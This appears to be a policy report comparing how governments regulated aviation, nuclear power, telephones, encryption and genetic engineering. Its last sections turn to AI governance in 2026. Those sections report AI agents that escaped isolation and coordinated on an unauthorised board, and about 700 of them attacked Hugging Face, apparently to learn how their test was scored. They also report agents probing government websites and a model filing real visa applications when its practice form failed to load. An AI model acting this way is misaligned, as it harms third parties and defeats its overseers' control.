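In 1958, Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a similar dual mandate to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety. Congress rewrote the mandate in October 1996. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* traces the change to criticism of the agency after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed that May, killing all 110 people on board.

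Sources disagree about how much the 1996 act changed. Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* describes the FAA after the act as responsible only for promoting safety. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, said that a note to the legislation replaced "promote" with "encourage" but added that this was not meant to change how the FAA worked. Her comment comes from a PBS chronology that a user reposted on a pilots' forum, in *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*, so it is weak evidence about the note. But federal law still requires the head of the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

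The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and without them the FAA would need many more engineers. But the manufacturer pays them, and finding a safety problem may delay its product. Delegation can therefore recreate the conflict of a dual mandate inside the company, even if the agency has no legal duty to promote the industry.

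Boeing's competition with Airbus made this conflict worse. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered Airbus aircraft the following July. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011 instead of designing a new aircraft. Because the MAX was derived from a jet the FAA had first certified in 1967, Boeing needed only an amended certificate. It could also tell airlines that their 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did.

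The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down, and designed the software to act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, and Boeing's authorised employees were also responsible for approving the safety assessment of MCAS. The FAA certified the first MAX on 8 March 2017.

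On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. On 7 November the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to such a failure, without naming MCAS. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346.

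China and Indonesia grounded the MAX the next day. Britain, the EU, Singapore and Australia banned it on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had no reason to do so. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after Canada. China was in a trade war with the United States and was developing its own airliner, which may have made its decision easier. But Chinese airlines flew more MAXs than those of any other country, so grounding them was expensive. The regulators that acted first did not have to worry about Boeing's future the way American officials did.

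The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the aircraft's accidents on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" resulting from regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If so, the rules were also inadequate, as the committee's staff concluded.

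### Whether separation works

The FAA certified the MAX more than 20 years after Congress changed its mandate, so changing an agency's legal duties is not enough to make it independent. The case is an imperfect test of separating promotion from regulation, though, because Congress had left the FAA with a duty to encourage aviation and the FAA had handed much of the certification work to Boeing. Boeing was also the only American maker of large airliners, which gave every president and many members of Congress a reason to want the MAX in service, whatever the FAA's duties were.

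Accident records do not settle whether combining the two roles makes flying less safe, either. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. But flying had already become much safer between 1958 and 1996, when the FAA was responsible for both promoting and regulating aviation. Airlines and manufacturers lose customers after a crash, so they often want the same thing as a safety regulator. Leniency did not help Boeing in the end. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost the company about $20 billion.

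Critics of the NRC say that separation made it too strict. In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, President Trump accused it of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against the most remote risks. Some evidence supports this view. After Three Mile Island the NRC tightened its rules, and it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1994 study that several utilities commissioned, 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. At Pennsylvania's Beaver Valley plant, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took 13.

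But licensing was already slowing down under the AEC. Longstreth and colleagues put the average wait for a construction permit at 13 months in 1966 and 37 in 1970, although Walker and Wellock give a smaller increase, from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970. Construction costs began to rise sharply in the 1970s, and orders for new reactors slowed before the accident at Three Mile Island. When interest returned in the 2000s, the NRC raised its staff by about a third to prepare, and by 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Most of those plans failed after a recession reduced demand for electricity and shale gas provided a cheaper way to generate it. New security requirements also added to the cost of reactors, but the NRC had no control over the price of gas.

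The NRC's strictness was also uneven. In 1997, when utilities were complaining about petty enforcement, congressional auditors found that the NRC had failed to make some plants correct safety problems. In 2000 the NRC introduced a system that grades problems by how much they matter for safety, which both the industry and a prominent nuclear critic praised. US reactors ran just over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s and more than 90 percent by about 2000. The operators deserve much of the credit, but the NRC's oversight evidently did not prevent the improvement.

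Congress has since returned part of the AEC's job to the NRC. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the NRC to adopt a mission of not limiting the safe use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC's new mission statement, from January 2025, includes "enabling" the deployment of civilian nuclear technology. The president's order added licensing deadlines and a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but warn that too much restructuring could slow the NRC down and reduce public trust in the industry. A regulator can consider the harm from delay without becoming a promoter, and it has to consider that harm in the calculation with *p*, *K* and *D*. The danger returns when officials have to show how many reactors they have licensed, because delay then hurts the agency more than the public.

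### How far the comparison with AI goes

Jay Clayton, who now heads the Super Intelligence Force, drew a comparison with aviation in September 2026. In some respects, the AEC is a closer match for an AI regulator than the FAA.

| | Nuclear power | Airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner of the technology | US government | Mostly private companies | Private companies |
| Visibility of accidents | High for a major accident, low for a design fault | High | Often low |
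| Life of a design | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Main producers | Four US reactor makers in 1972 | Boeing and Airbus | A few American and Chinese companies |

Government ownership gave the AEC its own laboratories, which AI regulators mostly lack. Those laboratories ran the tests that cast doubt on emergency cooling. Taking CAISI out of the Commerce Department might make it more independent, but it would not give it the means to find a fault that a developer had missed or kept quiet about.

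A dual mandate is probably more dangerous when accidents are hard to see. The FAA could defend the MAX for only three days after the second crash, because the crash was public and other governments had already acted. The AEC could keep its cooling tests quiet for months. An AI agency could likewise withhold its findings about a dangerous model, citing national security. Even developers miss some AI accidents at first, as happened with the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

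Boeing wanted the FAA to treat the 737 MAX as a modest update because a new design would have taken longer to approve. AI systems change faster than aircraft, so a developer under a licensing system would have the same incentive every few months, and its regulator would have to decide which updates needed full testing. But a developer can correct some faults in a day, while airlines waited 20 months for the MAX to return to service.

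A regulator is reluctant to stop any producer when there are only a few. Airlines could fly other aircraft while the MAX was grounded, but an agency that depends on an AI model would find it harder to replace.

The comparison is weakest for enforcement abroad. China could protect its passengers from the MAX because an aircraft needs permission to use a country's airspace. A government can ban an AI model at home, but the ban does not stop attackers abroad from using the model against the country. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, even the developer's own government cannot stop its use. Aircraft regulators also deal mainly with faults that neither the manufacturer nor the airline wants, while an AI regulator has to consider users who want to do harm with the model.

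## How telephones, encryption and genetic engineering were regulated

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and policed nuclear power, but for the telephone company AT&T, those roles fell to different departments. The Justice Department tried to break the company up, while the Defense Department, which relied on it for weapons work, tried to keep it whole. Defense mostly got its way in the 1950s but not in the 1980s. US security agencies later lost a similar dispute over encryption, when they tried to keep a control that the industry wanted removed. In genetic engineering, by contrast, the scientists themselves asked for limits and had federal rules within two years.

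### AT&T and the 1949 lawsuit

AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T owned and which made over 90 percent of American telephone equipment. On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. Four months later, President Truman urged AT&T to take over running Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. AT&T also built missiles for the military, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history.

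AT&T asked the Defense Department, one of its customers, to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended. According to Judge Harold Greene's opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982), the president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, made the request to the defense secretary in February 1952. Greene writes that the attorney general refused, but other accounts say AT&T got its suspension. Either way, the court record shows no activity between late 1951 and April 1953.

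In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the counsel's memo. Shortly afterwards Charles Wilson, the new defense secretary, sent Brownell a letter, drafted by AT&T, saying that separating Western Electric from AT&T would disrupt critical defense projects.

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free to almost anyone, license later ones for reasonable royalties, and stay out of businesses other than communications, including computers. AT&T had itself proposed compulsory licensing in 1954. By then its shares had risen about 11 percent more than the wider market's movements would predict, so investors evidently did not expect a harsh settlement.

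The Defense Department's support may not have been decisive. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated telephone companies, had told the Justice Department that separating Western Electric from AT&T was unnecessary. The head of the antitrust division also thought that confining AT&T to a regulated business would prevent excessive prices. But a House subcommittee that investigated the settlement blamed it on the Defense Department's lobbying and Brownell's reluctance to pursue the case.

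### Innovation after the patents became free

The decree opened 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force. To find out whether this helped other inventors, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared 4,533 of AT&T's patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 held by others. They matched the patents by year, technology and number of earlier citations, then counted how often other companies' later patents cited them. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, which makes it more likely that the decree caused the difference that followed.

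Over the first five years, citations of AT&T's patents rose 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. Citations are a rough measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them. But the number of new patents also grew faster in fields where AT&T's patents had become free than in similar fields where they had not.

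None of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A manufacturer could now use AT&T's patents to build a telephone, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The study's published version (2020) reports the same pattern. The decree did far more for industries that AT&T could not enter. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the lawsuit helped the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

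A government that wants to avoid breaking up a strategic AI developer could also ask it to share its technology. But publishing a frontier model would give attackers as well as start-ups access to it, a risk that few of AT&T's patents posed.

### The breakup of AT&T

The Justice Department sued AT&T again on 20 November 1974. According to its complaint in *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, AT&T's companies then served about 82 percent of American telephones. The department accused AT&T of using its local networks to hold back competing equipment makers and long-distance companies such as MCI. This time it wanted AT&T to give up the local companies as well as Western Electric.

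History of Computer Communications describes AT&T's strategy as challenging the legality of the suit, delaying it and seeking help from Congress. The company argued that the 1956 decree had already approved its structure and that the FCC should handle its disputes. The judge then handling the case asked the FCC for its view, and the FCC took more than a year to respond. Arguments over jurisdiction and access to documents halted most evidence gathering for over 30 months, and the trial did not begin until January 1981.

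By then Ronald Reagan was about to become president, and several of his senior officials wanted to drop the case. In February Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the attorney general that command of the country's nuclear weapons depended on AT&T's network. *AT&T: Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a book from the National Defense University, quotes that letter and an April letter in which Weinberger's deputy wrote that the Defense Department wanted the case dismissed. Commerce Department officials wanted to keep AT&T intact because they thought the country needed it to compete with Japan. A task force from several departments formally recommended that Reagan order the Justice Department to drop the suit.

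Reagan left the decision to William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, who promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs". The attorney general had recused himself over earlier ties to AT&T, but he still supported Baxter, mainly because he disliked other departments interfering in his own.

In June a Defense Department study predicted that a breakup would have a "lethal long-term effect" on emergency communications, and AT&T offered it as evidence in court. In a 1981 ruling in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Greene found that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, and that nobody involved seemed able to check them. AT&T received its copy about a week before the Justice Department did. Greene admitted the study because the Defense Department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than an independent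 one. In his 1982 opinion, he also cited the letter that AT&T had drafted for Wilson, which had helped the company in the 1950s, as a reason not to trust the two departments to protect the public on their own.

In September 1981 Greene ruled that the government's evidence so far showed that AT&T had broken the law in several ways. The company settled on 8 January 1982, agreeing to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which made up about three-quarters of its assets. It kept Western Electric and Bell Labs and could now enter the computer business. Greene demanded changes before he approved the settlement that August. *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry* (Congressional Research Service, 1984) dates the breakup to 1 January 1984, when the 22 companies became seven regional ones.

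The Defense Department got a single point of contact through which the government could reach all the local telephone companies in an emergency. Nobody knows how the divided network would have performed in a nuclear war, but the armed forces kept using commercial networks, so "lethal" was probably too strong a word. Customers had more reason to complain, because they paid more for local calls and reported worse service.

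The Defense Department used much the same argument in both cases. The argument failed in the second case because Baxter wanted to continue the suit and had the authority to do so. Greene also examined the settlement for months, whereas the judge in 1956 had approved the decree after a brief hearing. AT&T had become more willing to compromise because it wanted to sell computers.

### Encryption as a munition

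Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

For decades the US government put strong encryption on the same export list as weapons, because intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign communications. Under a 1992 arrangement, American software companies could easily export products with 40-bit keys but usually needed an individual licence for stronger ones. Americans could buy stronger encryption at home, so a company had to maintain two versions of its product or sell the weak one to everyone.

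In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise for telephones. It had a stronger 80-bit key, but two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key and release it for authorised wiretaps. Clipper was voluntary, although the government hoped to make it standard by buying it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed how users could avoid the wiretaps. A chip would accept a call only if it came with data that identified the caller's key to investigators, but a random forgery had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the check, so a computer could keep trying until one passed. The chip sold poorly, and foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls US agencies could decrypt.

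Export controls also applied to researchers. In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sent the State Department an encryption program he had written and papers explaining it. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the department classified the program as a "defense article" that he could not export without a licence. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that courts almost never reviewed such decisions, so an exporter's main hope was a constitutional claim. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the human-readable form of a program, was protected speech.

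The district court agreed with Bernstein. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* quotes its finding that the rules restricted teaching, publishing and writing to colleagues online when source code was involved. According to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*, in 1997 the court barred the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption licensing, from enforcing the rules, but the order was on hold during the government's appeal. On 6 May 1999 the appeals court ruled for Bernstein, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) treated the rules as a licensing system for publication, which the First Amendment rarely permits. xAI has since made free-speech arguments against state AI laws, though those laws do not require a licence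 to publish.

### Why the controls ended

While Bernstein was in court, foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American companies could not export. A 1999 survey led by the computer scientist Lance Hoffman found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The controls therefore cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreign buyers. More than 250 members of the House, a majority, sponsored a bill to relax them. Complying with the limits had also become dangerous, since in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days.

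The White House announced on 16 September 1999 that it would relax export controls on encryption. Under rules published in January 2000, companies could export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time government review, and researchers could post source code online if they notified the government. Further changes in October 2000 made it easier to export to the European Union and several other allies.

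Foreign competition was probably the main reason for the change. The Bernstein ruling covered only source code, and the government could have kept controlling finished products, where most of the money was. The appeals court also withdrew its ruling two weeks after the White House announcement so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the new rules came out before that panel decided anything. Still, the lawsuit gave the government a reason to settle the matter itself, and it best explains why the new rules treated source code so leniently.

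Relaxing the controls seems to have done more good than harm. Banks, shops and hospitals worldwide now use strong encryption to protect information from criminals. The federal courts' annual wiretap reports recorded no case between 2001 and 2011 in which encryption kept investigators from reading what they had intercepted, and recorded the first four in 2012. The reports don't cover foreign intelligence, where the losses may have been larger but remain secret. Encryption also became a greater obstacle for the police once it was standard on phones.

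The controls also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites still supported weak keys designed for export in the 1990s. An attacker could make a browser and one of these sites use such a key, then break it.

This history is a weaker argument against controls on AI models that are good at cyberattacks, because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a model like Anthropic's Mythos can help an attacker as easily as a defender. But an export control on AI would fail in the same way if foreign developers could offer equally good models. If American developers are only four to eight months ahead, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a control on a particular model may be useful for less than a year.

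### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could join DNA from different sources and copy it inside bacteria. Scientists at a conference that June worried that this technique, known as recombinant DNA, might create new diseases, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist who had already put off an experiment that would have placed DNA from a tumour virus in bacteria.

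In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that used DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines. Researchers appear to have respected the pause, although nobody could enforce it.

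About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. Some experiments could be done in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones would need sealed rooms or bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The group wanted to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter.

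The NIH could act quickly because it paid for much of the research. It could attach conditions to its grants without a new law, and a university that broke them could lose its funding. When Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH withdrew some of his grants. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research, and their leading scientists mostly knew one another. The people who best understood the danger had reported it themselves, so officials did not have to get the facts from a reluctant industry.

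Little money was at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first major company to use it, until April 1976. Rivalry between countries was not much of an obstacle either, because leading laboratories abroad joined the pause and Britain was preparing its own rules.

The process moved quickly, which made its weaknesses easier to overlook. The scientists at Asilomar were deciding how to regulate their own work, and they set aside questions about biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The NIH also funded the research it was policing.

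### When companies entered

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In February 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for everyone in the city, including businesses. Lawmakers introduced several bills in Congress to do the same nationwide, but many scientists who had supported the pause now lobbied against a law. They argued that new evidence had made the early fears look exaggerated, and some warned that American research would fall behind. None of the bills passed. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and invited companies to follow them voluntarily. That same year, British law required laboratories, including those run by companies, to notify the authorities of genetic engineering work.

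The genetic engineering guidelines affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Genentech built its genes from chemicals, which faced fewer restrictions than DNA taken from human cells. A rival team from Harvard wanted to use human DNA and had to work in a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech announced its success in September 1978. Its method was good regardless of the rules, but the rules also helped by slowing its competitor.

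By the time companies wanted to release genetically modified organisms outdoors, the government no longer controlled the timing alone. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a judge blocked the test because the NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. The test did not take place until 1987. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing agencies should regulate biotechnology under existing laws, and in 1987 the Agriculture Department issued a binding rule for many outdoor trials.

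No one has linked an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, and no accidents followed when the NIH relaxed its rules. The original precautions were therefore probably stricter than necessary, but they did little harm because the NIH could change them without waiting for Congress.

Anthropic's call in 2026 to slow down AI development resembles Berg's letter in that both came from people doing the work they wanted to restrain. But Berg's group did not need to persuade shareholders, and the NIH could enforce the resulting rules by withholding funding. Frontier AI developers raise most of their money from private investors, so a government would need to influence them in another way, such as through what it buys or by controlling their access to chips.

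### The three cases compared

In the table, the count starts with the 1949 lawsuit for AT&T and with the scientists' 1973 warning for genetic engineering. The encryption controls already existed, so the delay was in removing them, from Bernstein's request in 1992 to the new rules in 2000.

| | AT&T | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the delay | Defense Department support, AT&T's legal tactics, slow evidence gathering | Intelligence agencies and police, who wanted to keep access to communications | Little at first; later, opposition to a federal law covering companies |
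| Who defended the industry | Defense Department, joined by Commerce in 1981 | Software companies, many members of Congress, civil liberties groups | Scientists, later joined by biotechnology companies |
| Years from first alarm to binding rule | 7 to the 1956 decree, 35 to the breakup | Controls already in force; about 7.5 to relax them | 3 for federally funded laboratories, 14 for a federal rule on many outdoor trials |
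| What ended the delay | An antitrust chief with authority to continue, a sceptical judge, AT&T's wish to sell computers | Foreign competition, with added pressure from the Bernstein case | Conditions on NIH grants; for companies, use of existing laws |

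## What has made governments act sooner

Scientists called for the pause in genetic engineering before anyone got hurt, but governments more often act after a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. Within about eight months, Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. Reformers had been trying to pass a stronger law since 1933, so the deaths mainly sped up a bill already in Congress.

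### Triggers and responses in 2026

In 2026, the US government responded within about a month to several AI incidents and to one alarming new model. None of the responses in the table binds a developer.

| Trigger | Response | Days between | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic previews Mythos, April | Officials consider requiring government clearance for some models, early May | About 30 | No; the June order made review voluntary |
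| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act, 23 July | 10 | No; still a bill |
| OpenAI discloses that its agents probed US government websites, by 25 September | Six companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | About 4 | No; voluntary |
| Anthropic discloses that a model filed visa applications, early October | Three agencies publish practices for handling incidents, mid-October | 7 to 14 | No; voluntary |

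The plan considered in May was the strictest of these responses. According to National Law Review, it would have required some frontier models to get government clearance before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared it to the FDA's review of drugs. After the industry objected, President Trump signed an order for voluntary review instead. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the order to the day before OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules on 2 June. Alarm over Mythos had led the administration to consider licensing in about a month, and it dropped the compulsory part within another month.

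The Hugging Face attack began during a test of OpenAI's agents' hacking skills. METR, which investigated it in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

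The FRONTIER Act followed the attack within days, but its sponsors had already published most of its ideas in their June draft, so the attack can't have prompted them to start writing. The attack may have made the bill more urgent, but Congress has not passed the bill or the December drafts that would let the government halt AI models.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the leading AI companies on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The meeting took place 22 days after the attack ended, but the June order had already called for a testing framework, so it might have happened without the attack.

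### The White House accord

By late September OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

In the 29 September accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but nobody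 can enforce it in court.

The administration had other reasons to act besides the disclosures. In a poll taken that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. President Trump also had ties to the companies. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports him. A voluntary accord let the administration respond to voters without imposing requirements on its allies.

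The companies did not agree on deadlines for some of their main promises until 3 December, 65 days later. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that they will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

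### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, its vice chairs are the Pentagon's Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The outside participants include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, who had opposed the earlier version of the June order.

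The task force must report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, though its work can be extended. It will assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. Under its charter, which treats industry as the main manager of those risks, it will also look for ways to strengthen the government's response under existing law. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups.

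"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, while a leading country could deal with them better. But he has ruled out one way of using a lead for safety work, which is to pause the development of more advanced models.

In a television interview on 30 September, Clayton said that America had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time" and would do the same with AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he made a similar comparison with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to run and which both protects investors and helps companies raise money. The aviation agency once had a mandate to promote both aviation and safety, but Congress has rewritten it. Clayton's comparison also leaves out the agency's power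 to ground an aircraft without the manufacturer's agreement, which matters more than the mandate.

The October visa incident led Clayton to take a firmer position. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy did not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked Michael to design a process for reporting them.

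On 17 October Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering making such reports mandatory. By 12 November Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards, but developers still had no federal duty to report.

### Investigations under existing law

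The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating AI companies. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it. The FTC can force companies to hand over documents and sue them for deceiving customers, for example about a product's safety. But Ferguson, who leads the FTC, now also helps lead a task force whose job includes keeping America ahead in AI.

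On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which absorbed the group that had challenged state AI laws. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists the FBI and the department's antitrust, fraud and national security divisions among its members. According to Bracewell, prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they seek charges in AI cases. This could prevent contradictory cases, but it also gives political appointees a chance to delay a case against a company the president favours.

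On 3 December the Justice Department explained how prosecutors will judge companies' efforts to prevent AI-related crime. The guidance "creates no new legal obligations" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*), and unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. In October Clayton had said that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack. His statement is consistent with the guidance, because a company may owe damages for something that is not a crime. The guidance makes his statement sound less threatening to executives, but it still gives them a reason to look for problems, since prosecutors may give a company credit for finding and reporting misconduct quickly.

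The government's binding actions in 2026, the June order against Anthropic and the November chip rental rule, relied on existing export law. The 1937 poisonings helped a bill that was already before Congress. An incident therefore seems to make governments act sooner mainly when officials already have a power they can use or legislators have a bill they can pass. The 2026 cases are few and come from one administration, and a less cautious Congress might have passed the FRONTIER Act after the same attack.

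### Learning of problems sooner

Each of the remedies below would shorten a different part of the delay.

| Remedy | Delay it would shorten | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadlines | Between a company's discovery and the government's | State laws; federal practices are voluntary |
| Independent auditors | Before an outsider checks a company's claims | Promised in the accord; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
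| Embedded evaluators | Before an outsider sees an unreleased model | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Powers granted in advance | Between learning of a risk and acting on it | Mainly export controls |
| Capability thresholds | Before an outdated rule covers a new danger | State safety laws mostly use computing power and revenue |
| Fee funding | While an agency waits for money and staff | No federal fee on frontier developers |
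| Conditional rules | While countries wait for each other | None for frontier models |

Reporting deadlines are the least burdensome remedy. Since 2018 EU law has normally given organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data once they know of it. The burden is mostly paperwork, including reports of minor breaches that officials have to read. But as with the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, a deadline does not shorten the time a company takes to find a problem.

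The strongest objection is that a deadline may discourage companies from looking for problems, because it applies only once they know about one. American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The Super Intelligence Force has discussed similar legal protection for banks, energy companies and other critical businesses that report AI-powered attacks. Giving a developer the same protection would be harder to justify if it prevented victims from claiming damages.

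Independent auditors can check what a company does not report, but it matters who pays them. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for Enron. After Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress took 240 days to pass a law that restricted auditors' other work for the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. The law made companies' accounts more reliable but was expensive to follow, especially for small companies.

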